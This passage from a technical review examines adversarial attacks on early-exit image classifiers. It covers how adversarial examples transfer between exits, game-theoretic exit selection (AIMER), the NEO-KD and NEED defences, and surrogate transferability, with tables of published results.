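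Adding an exit need not take much computation. A frozen network always gives the same features for the same image, so the attacker can compute them once, store them and train the classifier on the stored values. For an exit halfway through a CIFAR-10 network, this means running the 50,000 training images forwards through half the layers. If forward and backward passes take equal computation, that is equivalent to 12,500 forward and backward passes through the whole network. A 20-step attack at that exit saves 10 such passes per image, so the savings would match the computation spent on the features after 1,250 images, provided that the examples fool the whole network as often as those from a full-depth attack.

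## What happens when the attacked exit is not the one that answers

An attacker saves computation by taking gradients at a shallow exit, but the network may produce its prediction at a deeper one. The third premise of Haque and Yang's argument requires the adversarial example to work there too. Within a single network, this depends mostly on how the owner trained the exits.

### The same attacks after different training

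Hu and colleagues ran 20-step PGD against each exit of their early-exit ResNet-38 in turn, with a bound of 8/255. They left the exit rule on, so each altered image got its answer from the first exit that was confident enough. They tested an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones, which had learned from attacks on the final exit, from average attacks (on the mean loss of all exits) or from max-average attacks (the best of the single attacks). The table gives the accuracy that remained, in percent, with depths estimated from the number of blocks before each exit:

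| Attacked exit | Exit depth | Undefended | Trained on final-exit attacks | Trained on average attacks | Trained on max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.12 | 12.02 | 71.56 | 69.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.01 | 5.58 | 66.67 | 63.11 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.04 | 42.73 | 60.65 | 60.72 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.06 | 34.95 | 50.17 | 47.82 |
| 5 | 72% | 0.06 | 41.77 | 44.83 | 45.53 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.11 | 41.68 | 45.83 | 44.12 |
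| Final | 100% | 0.13 | 42.74 | 47.52 | 49.82 |
| No attack | – | 92.43 | 83.74 | 82.42 | 83.79 |

On the undefended network, every attack reduced accuracy to 0.13% or less, including the attack on exit 1, which runs only about 6% of the network at each step. The exit 1 result is weak evidence that examples transfer between exits, because PGD can make exit 1 confidently wrong, and the network then outputs the wrong class without running the later exits. The attack on the final exit is better evidence, because an image could have left with the right answer at any of six earlier exits, and almost none did. But it shows transfer from a deep exit to shallow ones, and an attack that saves compute by targeting a shallow exit needs transfer in the other direction.

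Hu and colleagues included the loss at every exit in their adversarial training, but exits 1 and 2 remained vulnerable to attacks aimed at them because they had altered the training images to fool the final exit. Attacking exit 2, which requires running 22% of the network, reduced accuracy to 5.58%, compared with 42.74% for an attack on the final exit that ran the whole network.

The FGSM results suggest that confident errors at the early exits are the reason. With the thresholds Hu and colleagues list, an image leaves at exit 1 only if one class has a probability of at least about 90%. On the network trained on final-exit attacks, attacking exit 1 with FGSM left accuracy at 66.06%, compared with 12.02% for PGD. Most of the FGSM images probably didn't reach the confidence needed to leave early, so they went on to exits that training had made more resistant to attack.

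After training on average attacks, the shallowest exit became the least effective one to attack. Attacking exit 1 left accuracy at 71.56%, only 11 points below the accuracy on clean images, while attacking exit 6 left it at 45.83%. An exit trained this way can still be wrong, but it is probably confident in its wrong answers less often. When it isn't confident, the image continues to deeper exits, where changes made for exit 1 have little effect.

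Exits in the second half of the network were better targets than those at either end. With average-attack training, attacking exit 5 did more damage than attacking the final exit and used only 72% of the network's computation. With max-average training, attacking exit 4 also did more damage than attacking the final exit and used only 56%. Average attacks were stronger still, leaving accuracies of 42.09% and 43.32% respectively, but they run the whole network.

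The attack on exit 1 is weak after average-attack training, but it lowers accuracy the most for the computation it uses. Its 20 steps take as much computation as 1.1 forward and backward passes through the whole network, and checking the result adds half a pass. It lowers accuracy by 10.9 points with a total of 1.6 passes. The attack on exit 5 lowers accuracy by 37.6 points but takes 14.9 passes, so the attack on exit 1 lowers accuracy nearly three times as much per pass.

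This advantage is useful only to an attacker who has plenty of images and doesn't mind which ones succeed. An attacker who instead wants as many successes as possible from a fixed set could try exit 1 first, then exit 5 on the remaining images. If exit 5 would have worked on the easy images anyway, starting with exit 1 reduces the total computation by only about 2%.

The weakness at early exits also varies with the architecture. A MobileNetV2 with two early exits, trained on final-exit attacks, kept 46.69% accuracy when the final exit was attacked and 37.40% when exit 1 was attacked, a much smaller gap than on the ResNet. On a small network for handwritten digits, the same training protected exit 2 almost completely (98.14% accuracy) but exit 1 much less (60.50%).

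### Transfer from deep exits to shallow ones, and back

Haque and Yang tested the deep-to-shallow direction by attacking the final output and recording the earliest exit at which the label changed. In the white-box test, more than 77% of the examples changed the label at the first exit, on all three architectures and both datasets. The attacks were less effective when computed on a surrogate model. On CIFAR-10, more than 45% of those examples did not change the label at VGG-16's first exit.

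The 77% could overstate transfer. Shallow exits often disagree with the final exit on clean images, and Haque and Yang don't explain how they treated those cases. If they counted them as changes, some of the changes had nothing to do with the attack. The test also doesn't show whether the exits in between were wrong, since it records only the first change.

Haque and Yang conclude from the VGG-16 result that placing the first exit earlier makes it more robust. VGG-16 has its first exit after two layers, whereas the other two networks do more computation before theirs. But the three networks differ in many other ways, and Haque and Yang did not test different exit positions within any one of them.

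Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found much less transfer to earlier layers. When an attack made their classifier label a dog as a car, the features in its middle layers still looked mostly like those of a dog. They built a defence on this by adding classifiers to several layers and combining their predictions. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

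The middle layers were easy to fool once an attacker targeted them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a version of the defence with the published code and reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11%. The defence combined the layers' scores with a complicated rule that hid useful gradients. To compute their attack, Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, which makes the attack similar to an average attack on an early-exit network. They also averaged gradients over the random changes that the defence makes to each image.

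The most complete measurements of transfer between exits come from *NEO-KD*, which used a Multi-Scale Dense Network with seven exits on CIFAR-100. The researchers adversarially trained it on max-average attacks, then ran 50-step PGD against each exit separately. They used only images that every exit had classified correctly, and checked all seven exits afterwards regardless of confidence. These are some of the attack success rates, in percent:

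| Attacked exit | Exit 1 fooled | Exit 4 fooled | Exit 7 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.55 | 17.77 | 12.89 |
| 4 | 27.30 | 73.32 | 23.38 |
| 7 | 16.38 | 17.63 | 80.03 |

An attack on exit 1 fooled that exit most of the time despite the network's adversarial training, but only about one in eight of the examples also fooled the final exit. Transfer was poor in both directions and fell with the distance between exits. An attack on exit 7 fooled exit 6 on 35.59% of images and exit 1 on 16.38%. Exit 4 was the best single target for an attacker who doesn't know which other exit will answer. Attacks on it fooled the other six exits 28% of the time on average, compared with 18% for attacks on exit 1.

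The 16% rate from the last exit to the first is far below Haque and Yang's 77%. Adversarial training is one difference, but the architectures also differ, and Haque and Yang seem to have allowed larger changes to the images. Results within one network also don't carry over to separate networks, where adversarial training can increase transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports this increase for PGD examples passed between adversarially trained classifiers.

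### Exit mismatch

Xu and colleagues call the problem attack-defence mismatch. In their setup, the attacker picks a set of exits to attack, and the network answers from a set of exits by averaging their scores. Exit mismatch occurs whenever the two sets differ. It can take four forms, shown here for a network that answers from exits 2 and 3:

| Relation between the sets | Attacked exits | Why the attack is weaker |
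|---|---|---|
| Too few exits attacked | 3 | Exit 2 partly corrects the error at exit 3 |
| Too many exits attacked | 1, 2 and 3 | Some of the change goes towards fooling exit 1, which has no effect on the answer |
| No exits in common | 1 | The attack depends entirely on transfer |
| Partial overlap | 1 and 2 | Exit 3 partly corrects the error, and some of the change is wasted on exit 1 |

Xu and colleagues assume that attacking exactly the exits that answer is always at least as effective as attacking any other set. They base this on measurements of adversarially trained networks and have not proved it. The measurements include a few exceptions, which they think came from testing too few images.

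To isolate the effect, Xu and colleagues attacked each exit of the four-exit ResNet-18 that always answers from exit 3, using CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

| Attacked exit | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| 3 (the one that answers) | 52.8 | 45.9 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 56.5 | 54.1 |
| All four, average attack | 56.5 | 52.1 | 50.5 |

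An attack on exit 4, the final exit, runs every layer but did less damage than an attack on exit 3, which stops earlier. An attacker who knew that this network answers from exit 3 would therefore do more damage with less compute by attacking that exit instead of the final one. But a network that always answers from exit 3 never uses the layers above it, so it is effectively a smaller static network.

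Increasing the number of steps from one to 100 did not lower accuracy at all when the attack used exit 1, but lowered it by almost 10 points when the attack used exit 3. The later steps on exit 1 presumably exploit details that matter only to that exit, much as repeated FGSM can overfit to a surrogate. AutoAttack, normally stronger than PGD, left accuracy at 80.2% when it used exit 1. Xu and colleagues suspect that its gradient-free components fail to produce changes that work at other exits.

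### Choosing exits by solving a game

Since the best exits to attack depend on which exits answer, Xu and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to lower accuracy and the defender tries to raise it. Their method for evaluating defences, adaptive evaluation of multi-exit robustness (AIMER), finds the attacker's best choice of exits. It doesn't change the attack algorithm, so it works with PGD, AutoAttack or any other attack.

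Let $M_{ij}$ be the robust accuracy when the attacker uses set $i$ and the network answers from set $j$, and let $s_j$ be the share of answers from set $j$. AIMER attacks the set

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_j M_{ij}\, s_j$$

AIMER estimates each $M_{ij}$ on a small sample of images. The shares $s_j$ are known if the network always uses the same exits or picks them at random with published probabilities. For a network with an ordinary exit rule, AIMER estimates the shares by running an average attack and counting how often each exit answers.

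A network with two exits is small enough to work through by hand. The attacker can use exit 1, exit 2 or both, and the network answers from one exit at a time. These accuracies are invented:

| Attacked exits | Exit 1 answers | Exit 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 46% | 56% |

Suppose exit 1 answers for 60% of images. The expected accuracies are then:

- Exit 1: $0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 70 = 52\%$
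- Exit 2: $0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 50 = 56\%$
- Both: $0.6 \times 46 + 0.4 \times 56 = 50\%$

AIMER would attack both exits. If exit 1 answered for 80% of images, the results would be 46%, 58% and 48%, and AIMER would attack exit 1 alone. It switches when exit 1 answers for 70% of images. A shallow attack can therefore be the strongest, but only when the network usually answers from the shallow exit.

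AIMER accounts only for accuracy, not for the computation each attack takes. If exit 1 is halfway through the network, the attack on exit 1 in the first case takes half as much computation as the attack on both exits, and leaves 52% accuracy instead of 50%. An attacker with limited computation would probably prefer it. Finding the attack that takes the least computation, rather than the strongest one, would require adding computation to the payoff.

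The method also has difficulty with ordinary early exiting because the attack changes which exits answer. AIMER counts exits under an average attack but may attack a different set. The sum above also treats the exit as independent of the image, although easy images exit earlier than hard ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is only a stand-in for the real exit rule.

Their largest improvement comes from the ResNet-18 that always answers from exit 3. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 42.40% with AIMER and 55.92% with the max-average attack, a difference of 13.52 points. AIMER was given the answering exit in advance, so a large improvement is unsurprising.

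The improvement was much smaller on networks that used a confidence-based exit rule. With 20-step PGD, AIMER lowered robust accuracy 0.1 to 2.6 points further than the best of three standard choices (the final exit, the average attack and the max-average attack). But the best standard choice varied between networks, and always attacking the final exit could work badly. On L2W-DEN, a multi-exit design, it left 51.2% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for AIMER.

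Xu and colleagues also measure how badly two sets of exits match. For attacked exits $E_a$ and answering exits $E_d$, the mismatch rate is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|E_a \cap E_d|}{|E_a \cup E_d|}$$

The measure is 0 when the attacked and answering exits are the same and 1 when they have none in common. When exit 3 answers, attacking all four exits gives 0.75, while attacking only exit 1 or only exit 4 gives 1. But accuracy was 56.5% after the attack on exit 4 and 75.4% after the attack on exit 1. The measure does not account for how far apart the exits are, which matters a great deal for transfer. Xu and colleagues recognize that treating all exits as equally different makes the measure imprecise.

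### What AIMER costs

The partial attacks that took 3.9 milliseconds per image, against 13.5 for the max-average attack, used exits that AIMER had chosen. Choosing them takes about 102 seconds of preparation, so AIMER becomes cheaper overall only after roughly

$$\frac{101{,}870}{13.54 - 3.88} \approx 10{,}500$$

images. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. A single PGD evaluation would therefore take slightly longer with AIMER, at about 141 seconds against 135. The preparation pays off when researchers reuse it. For six attack algorithms run five times each, the totals were 8.3 hours with AIMER and 30.4 hours with the max-average attack.

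The other obvious way to deal with uncertain exits is to average over them. Expectation over transformation (EoT), a standard technique against randomized defences, computes several gradients at each step, each with a different random choice, and follows their mean. Xu and colleagues compared the two on the same architecture with a confidence-based exit rule:

| Method | Robust accuracy | Time per image (ms) |
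|---|---|---|
| EoT, 1 sample | 50.93% | 3.85 |
| EoT, 5 samples | 47.37% | 19.3 |
| EoT, 10 samples | 45.79% | 38.7 |
| EoT, 20 samples | 45.12% | 77.8 |
| AIMER | 45.22% | 3.88 |

AIMER matched the strength of 20-sample averaging in a twentieth of the time per image. Including preparation, it takes less total time after about 1,400 images. AIMER took about as long per image as EoT with one sample, so its advantage comes from computing one gradient per step instead of 20. The result therefore doesn't show that stopping early saves time.

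Because AIMER tries every possible set of exits, preparing for seven exits would require about eight times as many attacks as preparing for four. An attacker could run fewer attacks by considering only single exits and the average attack, but might miss a better combination.

### NEO-KD: training exits to make different mistakes

A network's owner can respond to low-compute attacks on shallow exits by making adversarial examples transfer less between exits. NEO-KD is designed to do this by adding two losses to adversarial training. Both use knowledge distillation, in which one prediction serves as the training target for another.

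One of the losses trains each exit's prediction on an altered image to match the average prediction of that exit and its immediate neighbours on the clean image. Using only neighbours gives the exits different targets. Training every exit to copy the final one, a common way to improve early exits, makes the exits more alike. In the seven-exit network on CIFAR-100, this copying raised the rate at which attacks on exit 1 succeeded at the final exit from 12.89% to 19.52%.

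The other loss gives each exit a different random selection of wrong classes, redrawn on every pass through the data. For example, with three exits, four classes and an altered image of a horse, exit 1 might learn to divide its probability between "horse" and "dog", exit 2 between "horse" and "cat", and exit 3 between "horse" and "deer". The idea is that a change that pushes one exit towards "dog" should then be less likely to fool the others.

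NEO-KD lowered the average success rate at exits other than the attacked one from 23.68% to 20.12%. For the cheapest attack, on exit 1, success at the final exit fell from 12.89% to 10.12%. *NEO-KD* presents this as reduced transfer, but the attacks also became less successful at the exits they targeted. Averaged over the seven exits, that rate fell from 77% to 61%. Relative to direct success, transfer actually rose slightly:

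$$\frac{23.68}{77.2} \approx 0.31, \qquad \frac{20.12}{60.8} \approx 0.33$$

NEO-KD therefore made every exit harder to fool, but there is little sign that it made the exits more independent of one another. The result is similar for the attacker either way, since fewer adversarial examples crafted against shallow exits work.

Robust accuracy improved moderately. Under average attacks, the mean over all exits rose from 40.04% to 44.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.58% to 29.98% on ImageNet. Neither loss was very effective alone on CIFAR-10. The neighbour loss reached 40.97%, and the wrong-class loss reached 39.01%, which is below the baseline. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed on Tiny ImageNet, at 48.97% compared with 48.48%.

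Tests with supposedly stronger attacks are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-100, NEO-KD's accuracy was 22.82% under 100-step PGD but 39.35% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack as adapted to several exits was clearly the weaker attack. The AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner results are identical to two decimal places at all seven exits, which suggests a copying error. The researchers tested average and max-average attacks, but did not test attacks on sets of exits chosen to match the exits that produce the answers.

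### NEED: answering from a random exit

Xu and colleagues' defence, Nash equilibrium enhanced defense (NEED), makes mismatch harder for an attacker to avoid. It randomly picks which exits will answer, regardless of confidence. The attacker knows the selection probabilities but not which exits were picked for a particular image.

*Aegis* (2023) had earlier randomized exits to defend against bit-flip attacks, which corrupt a network's stored weights. It picks a random group of exits and uses the output of the first confident exit in that group, so it keeps part of the ordinary exit rule.

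NEED chooses its probabilities to give the best result against an attacker who responds as well as possible. In the two-exit example, let $q$ be the probability of answering from exit 1. The three attacks then leave these accuracies, in percent:

$$\text{exit 1: } 70 - 30q, \qquad \text{exit 2: } 50 + 10q, \qquad \text{both: } 56 - 10q$$

If the network always answers from exit 2 ($q = 0$), the best attack reduces accuracy to 50%. Raising $q$ weakens the attack on exit 2 but strengthens the attack on both exits. The two attacks leave equal accuracy when $50 + 10q = 56 - 10q$, which gives $q = 0.3$ and an accuracy of 53%, the highest that any $q$ can guarantee. The attacker can hold accuracy to 53% whichever exit answers by choosing between the two attacks with equal probability. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.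 For larger networks, Xu and colleagues find the equilibrium by linear programming.

In this equilibrium, the attacker doesn't use the low-compute attack on exit 1, because it would leave accuracy at 61%. NEED also removes the main reason shallow attacks work so well on poorly defended early exits. A confident error at exit 1 no longer stops the network, so the attack succeeds only if the network picks exit 1 or the example transfers to the exit it does pick.

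*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the classifier and the attacker can randomize, and argues that randomizing could make classifiers substantially more robust. How much a real network gains from choosing its exit at random depends on how poorly adversarial examples transfer between its exits.

Xu and colleagues measured gains of a few points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With AIMER choosing the exits for 20-step PGD, NEED reached 52.77% robust accuracy, compared with 51.30% for the same network with a confidence-based exit rule and 49.82% for a separate static ResNet-18. Changing the exit does little when an attack on one exit fools nearly all of them. On a VGG-16 without adversarial training, NEED raised accuracy under the same attack only from 0.11% to 1.70%.

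On an adversarially trained VGG-16, the gain depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Static VGG-16 | With NEED | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.86% | 50.61% | 2.75 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.13% | 47.03% | 0.90 |
| EoT-PGD, 20 steps | 46.43% | 46.63% | 0.20 |
| AutoAttack | 43.09% | 46.07% | 2.98 |

The gain almost disappears under EoT-PGD, the attack designed for randomized networks. With three other kinds of adversarial training, it ranged from 0.09 to 2.78 points under EoT-PGD. One reason to trust these smaller figures more than the AutoAttack ones is that AutoAttack also greatly overstated the strength of the randomized multi-layer defence in Zhang and colleagues' work.

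NEED also assumes that the attacker gets one attempt per image. If an example fools only exit 1, and the network uses that exit 30% of the time, submitting it five times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$. The network's owner could prevent this by always using the same exits for the same image, but an attacker might then get a new random selection by changing a single pixel slightly.

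The defence may also use much of the computation that early exits were meant to save. In the two-exit example, with exit 1 halfway through the network, NEED runs 85% of the network on average, for easy and hard images alike. Xu and colleagues report NEED's accuracy but not its average exit depth.

Both defences protect only the networks that use them. An attacker who trains their own early-exit surrogate, as in Haque and Yang's experiment, can leave out NEO-KD's extra losses and choose which exit to attack. The attack succeeds only if examples from a shallow exit also fool a separate target.

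## Whether examples made at early exits fool other networks

Haque and Yang found that adversarial examples transferred more from early-exit networks to static ones than the other way round. One explanation they offered is that early-exit networks use fewer parameters, so they have lower variance and a smaller "feature space for adversarial samples". The paper they cite for this is about attacks on speech recognition, so the explanation still needs testing on image classifiers.

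### What "lower variance" would have to mean

Adding exits to VGG-16 adds parameters, so the claim about parameters is literally wrong. It makes sense only for images that leave early. An image that leaves at the first exit uses only VGG-16's first two layers, which hold about 39,000 of the roughly 14.7 million weights in its convolutional layers, or about 0.3%.

The asymmetry could arise simply because the early-exit network has fewer adversarial examples. Suppose that, out of 100 altered images, 60 fool the static network, 30 fool the early-exit network and 24 fool both. Then 80% of the images that fool the early-exit network also fool the static one (24 of 30), but only 40% of those that fool the static network also fool the early-exit one (24 of 60). Any two networks, with or without early exits, would show this pattern if one were harder to fool than the other.

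Haque and Yang's Finding 8 is that early exits resist examples from smaller surrogates better than examples from larger ones. This also fits badly with the idea that fewer parameters make a better surrogate, but it is weak evidence against that idea because it again comes from comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which also differ in their number of classes.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

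A measurable definition of variance comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, as part of a more general account. Let $g$ be the target's input gradient and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. The attacker can't see $g$, so they change the image along $\hat g$ by a total distance $\epsilon$. If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

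$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of $g$ depends only on the target. A larger gradient makes the target easier to fool from any surrogate. The cosine measures alignment, and equals 1 when the attacker has the target's own gradient.

FGSM uses only the signs of $\hat g$. Let $a$ be the share of the target gradient's total magnitude that falls on pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. The attack then raises the loss by $2a - 1$ times as much as a white-box attack would. With $a = 0.65$, it achieves 30% of the white-box rise, and with $a = 0.60$ it achieves 20%. A small loss of agreement at an early exit could therefore reduce the attack's effect by a third.

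Demontis and colleagues define variability as the variance of the surrogate's loss over different training sets $D$ drawn from the same source:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\hat\ell(x,y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[\hat\ell(x,y)\right]^2$$

If retraining the surrogate on similar data changes its loss a lot, the attack may be finding inputs where the loss is high only for that one copy. The target's loss is unlikely to be high on the same inputs.

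They tested this on handwritten eights and nines, with a simpler and a more complex version of several kinds of classifier. They trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. For all five kinds of classifier that gradient attacks can handle, examples made on the simpler surrogate transferred significantly better ($p < 0.01$). With ten repetitions, a two-sided binomial test reaches that level only if the simpler surrogate does better every time. Simpler surrogates also had less variable losses, and they still did well with a fifth of the training data. An experiment on detecting Android malware gave similar results.

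Simpler targets also had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool. If early-exit networks count as simpler, the account predicts that they are better surrogates and harder to fool, as Haque and Yang found.

It is far from clear that early-exit networks are simpler than static ones. To vary the complexity of neural networks, Demontis and colleagues changed the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept the number of layers and parameters the same. They also warn that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. An early-exit network has extra classifiers and often a different training loss, so its complexity relative to a static network needs to be measured.

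### What an early exit could improve or harm

An exit on the surrogate doesn't affect the size of the target's gradient. It could make the surrogate's loss vary less between training runs, since the loss at a shallow exit depends on fewer layers, but a small classifier working from poor features might instead vary more.

To test this, an experimenter could train ten early-exit and ten static surrogates on resampled images, calculate $V$ at every exit, and check whether examples made at exits with lower $V$ transfer better to the same targets. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* showed that random starting weights alone can affect transfer, so one surrogate of each type would not be enough.

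Attacking at an early exit could increase or decrease alignment with the target network. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared standard convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers respond to the same images. Scores for pairs of networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, and similarity was highest in the early layers, probably because most networks start by detecting edges and textures. On this evidence, an attack on shallow features should disturb features that the target also computes.

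But two networks can compute the same feature and use it differently. Suppose exit 1 distinguishes horses from dogs mainly by the texture of the coat, because its features contain little else of use. A deeper classifier may have the same texture information but rely mostly on the shape of the head and legs. An attack that follows the gradient at exit 1 would then use most of the allowed change to alter texture, which would have little effect on the deeper classifier.

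Overall similarity between networks also doesn't reliably predict which surrogate works best. In Klause and Bunzel's comparison, DenseNets had low similarity scores with every other architecture, yet a DenseNet was the best surrogate in the experiments that come closest to a single-exit attack.

### Attacks through part of a network

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) attached small classifiers to several layers of frozen ImageNet networks. Each classifier recognized one class, such as "fire truck". To get a photograph of a goose labeled "fire truck", the attacker ran it through the network up to the chosen layer, applied that layer's fire-truck classifier, and adjusted the image along the gradient that raised the classifier's probability. The attack did not use the layers above.

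These are targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target network outputs the class the attacker chose. For each attack, the table gives the percentage of examples that the target misclassified and the percentage that it assigned to the chosen class. The bound was 16/255, and both networks had classified all the original images correctly.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 |
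|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on the final output | 45.5 / 2.2 | 44.3 / 2.9 |
| Classifier at a middle layer | 64.3 / 18.1 | 56.4 / 12.6 |
| The same, plus a reward for changing the layer's features | 81.7 / 30.9 | 82.6 / 24.3 |

This is the best evidence that an attack through part of a network can transfer better than one through all of it. The extra reward in the last row is consistent with the finding in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally increase transfer.

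How well the examples transferred depended heavily on the depth of the layer used to make them. On DenseNet-121, the best was layer 7, where 0 is near the input and 12 is near the output. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that earlier layers have not yet formed the concepts of the classes, while later ones adapt those concepts to one particular network. If so, the exits that take the least computation do not produce the examples that transfer best. The best layer was the same for every target, so an attacker could find it by testing two networks of their own.

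The choice of surrogate mattered even more. At their best layers, DenseNet-121 averaged 34% targeted success, ResNet-50 18% and VGG-19 only 2.3%. DenseNet-121 has the most layers of the three but the fewest parameters, at about 8 million, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50 and 144 million for VGG-19. The ranking therefore supports Haque and Yang's explanation if simplicity means few parameters, but contradicts it if it means few layers. Three networks that also differ in design are too few to show which meaning is right.

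*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, measured how much the upper layers add. DenseNet-121 predicted the attacker's chosen class for 19.4% of the examples made by attacking a single middle layer of ResNet-50. Including the loss at the final output raised this to 40.3%, and using five middle layers plus the output raised it to 57.9%. But the rate of errors of any kind was 90.3% with the single layer, 84.4% with the output added, and 90.9% with five layers and the output. Running the whole network therefore gains an attacker almost nothing unless they want a specific wrong answer.

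The researchers also found that class probabilities at the best middle layer correlate only weakly with those at the surrogate's output. An example can therefore fail to produce the chosen class on the surrogate and still transfer, so checking examples at the surrogate's final exit could discard useful ones.

The targeted rates are more trustworthy than the error rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that at a bound of 16/255, untargeted success may come from general distortion of the image rather than from weaknesses the networks share. The same objection applies to Haque and Yang's results, since their bound seems to have been even larger.

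These experiments also differ from an attack on an early-exit network because each classifier recognized only one class and the underlying networks were trained only for their final outputs. Training exits jointly with the network could change the features in the middle layers that made the attack work.

### A classifier on every block of a vision transformer

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, built exits into a surrogate to attack them together. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. It adds a class token, which collects information from the patch tokens as they all pass through a series of blocks with the same structure. Normally, a classifier is applied to the class token only after the last block. Because the token stays the same size throughout, the same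 classifier can be applied after every block, which turns a 12-block transformer into 12 classifiers.

Naseer and colleagues call this a self-ensemble. Their attack raises the loss of all the classifiers together, much like an average attack on an early-exit network. Without further training, the first six classifiers had almost no accuracy, because the shared classifier had been trained only on the last block's token. The researchers therefore added a small module after each block to combine the class token with a summary of the patches, and trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet.

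The table gives the share of images, in percent, whose label changed on the target after a 10-step PGD attack with a bound of 16/255. The three figures are for attacks on the last block only, on all blocks, and on all blocks with the trained modules:

| Surrogate | Parameters (millions) | Target: ResNet-152 | Target: ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 5 | 24.0 → 24.6 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 39.8 → 58.6 |
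| DeiT-S | 22 | 25.0 → 27.7 → 38.9 | 37.8 → 44.3 → 60.9 |
| DeiT-B | 86 | 25.6 → 32.8 → 49.1 | 34.1 → 43.6 → 56.9 |

Most of the improvement came from training the modules, so classifiers at intermediate depths seem to help mainly when they are accurate. Results on MLP-Mixer, a related architecture whose early blocks were more informative from the start, support this. Attacking all its blocks raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 from 16.7% to 32.4% without any training, and the modules added only two more points. This is encouraging for early-exit surrogates, because their exits are already trained. The improvement also held on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where examples made on DeiT-B fooled ResNet-50 52.3% of the time with the modules, up from 26.2%.

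Surrogates with more parameters did not always produce examples that transferred better. With MI-FGSM on the last block, examples made on the smallest surrogate, DeiT-T, fooled ViT-L more often than those made on the largest, DeiT-B (63.8% against 57.5%). With all blocks and the trained modules, DeiT-B's examples did slightly better on ViT-L (81.3% against 79.1%) and much better on ResNet-152 (70.2% against 54.0%). A small surrogate can look better because the attack makes poor use of a large one.

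The self-ensemble attack runs all the blocks at every step, so it doesn't test attacks that stop early. With the trained modules, it took longer than an ordinary attack. The transfer results come from attacking all the blocks together, so they don't show how well examples made with a single shallow classifier would transfer.

The method is harder to use on other networks. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) objects that many vision transformers have too few class tokens, and that training the modules takes time and requires ImageNet's training images. Naseer and colleagues make up for the lack of class tokens by averaging the patch tokens. On a ResNet-50, whose layers produce outputs of different sizes, each intermediate classifier needs an extra layer to match the final one. Transfer still improved, but considerably less than on DeiT-S, a transformer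 of similar size. This matters here because Haque and Yang's surrogates were all convolutional.

### Gradient lost in the backward pass

A shorter path through the network might also help because less of the gradient would be lost on its way back to the image. Wang, Tong and He (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* that common layers block much of it. A ReLU, the usual activation function, turns negative values into zero and passes no gradient back through them. Max-pooling over a 2×2 square keeps the largest of four values, so the other three receive no gradient.

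These zeros are correct for very small changes to the image, but an attack makes larger ones. A unit just below zero may switch on after a few steps, and the first gradient doesn't account for this. Different networks also have different units off, so a gradient full of zeros may work better against the surrogate than against the target.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-50 surrogate. Randomly removing more of the gradient between two stages of the network reduced transfer for all three attacks they tried. Replacing zeros at ReLUs with ones increased transfer, most of all when they replaced every zero. For max-pooling, replacing about 30% worked best. Their final method uses smooth approximations for both kinds of layer in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Averaged over nine targets, it raised the success rate of PGD from 17.6% to 37.1% and that of MI-FGSM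 from 26.9% to 47.0%.

An early exit avoids some of this loss because the gradient passes through fewer layers. From an exit after VGG-16's second layer, it passes through two ReLUs instead of 13 or more. But Inkawhich and colleagues had the most success with middle layers, which suggests that lost gradient isn't the main obstacle to transfer. If it were, the shallowest layers should give the best results. The poorer features at shallow depths probably work against any benefit of a shorter path.

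The repair also works on static networks without removing any layers, so a fair comparison would apply it to both types of surrogate.

### Surrogates and adversarially trained targets

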